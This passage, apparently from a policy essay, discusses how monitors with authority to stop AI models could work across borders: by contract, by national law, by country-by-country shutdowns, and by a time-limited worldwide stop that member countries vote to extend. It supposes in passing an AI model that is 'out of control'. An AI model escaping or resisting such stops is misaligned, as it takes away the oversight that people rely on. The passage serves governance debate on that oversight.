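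Contracts are a quicker way to give a monitor authority across borders. California's grid operator is the reliability coordinator for much of the American west and, by agreement, for part of Baja California in Mexico. An AI company could sign a similar agreement with a foreign monitor. The company's customers in third countries would not have agreed to it, but they could at least learn of it before buying.

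A country could also require every company that sells AI there to obey its monitor. This is a normal condition of doing business if a stop affects only users in that country. But a company that can't separate its users by country may have to stop a model for everyone, as Anthropic did, and one country with a large market could then decide what the rest of the world may use. The law should require companies to be able to stop a model country by country, except when the model itself is the danger.

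If an AI model is out of control, stopping it in only one country is useless. Governments would then want a worldwide stop, and a country could reasonably object that others had made the decision for it. One compromise would let any member country trigger a stop of a few hours, but require a vote to extend it. A country that misused this power could lose it. A country that had never joined would have no duty to obey the monitor, even if its companies used chips that the monitor could switch off.
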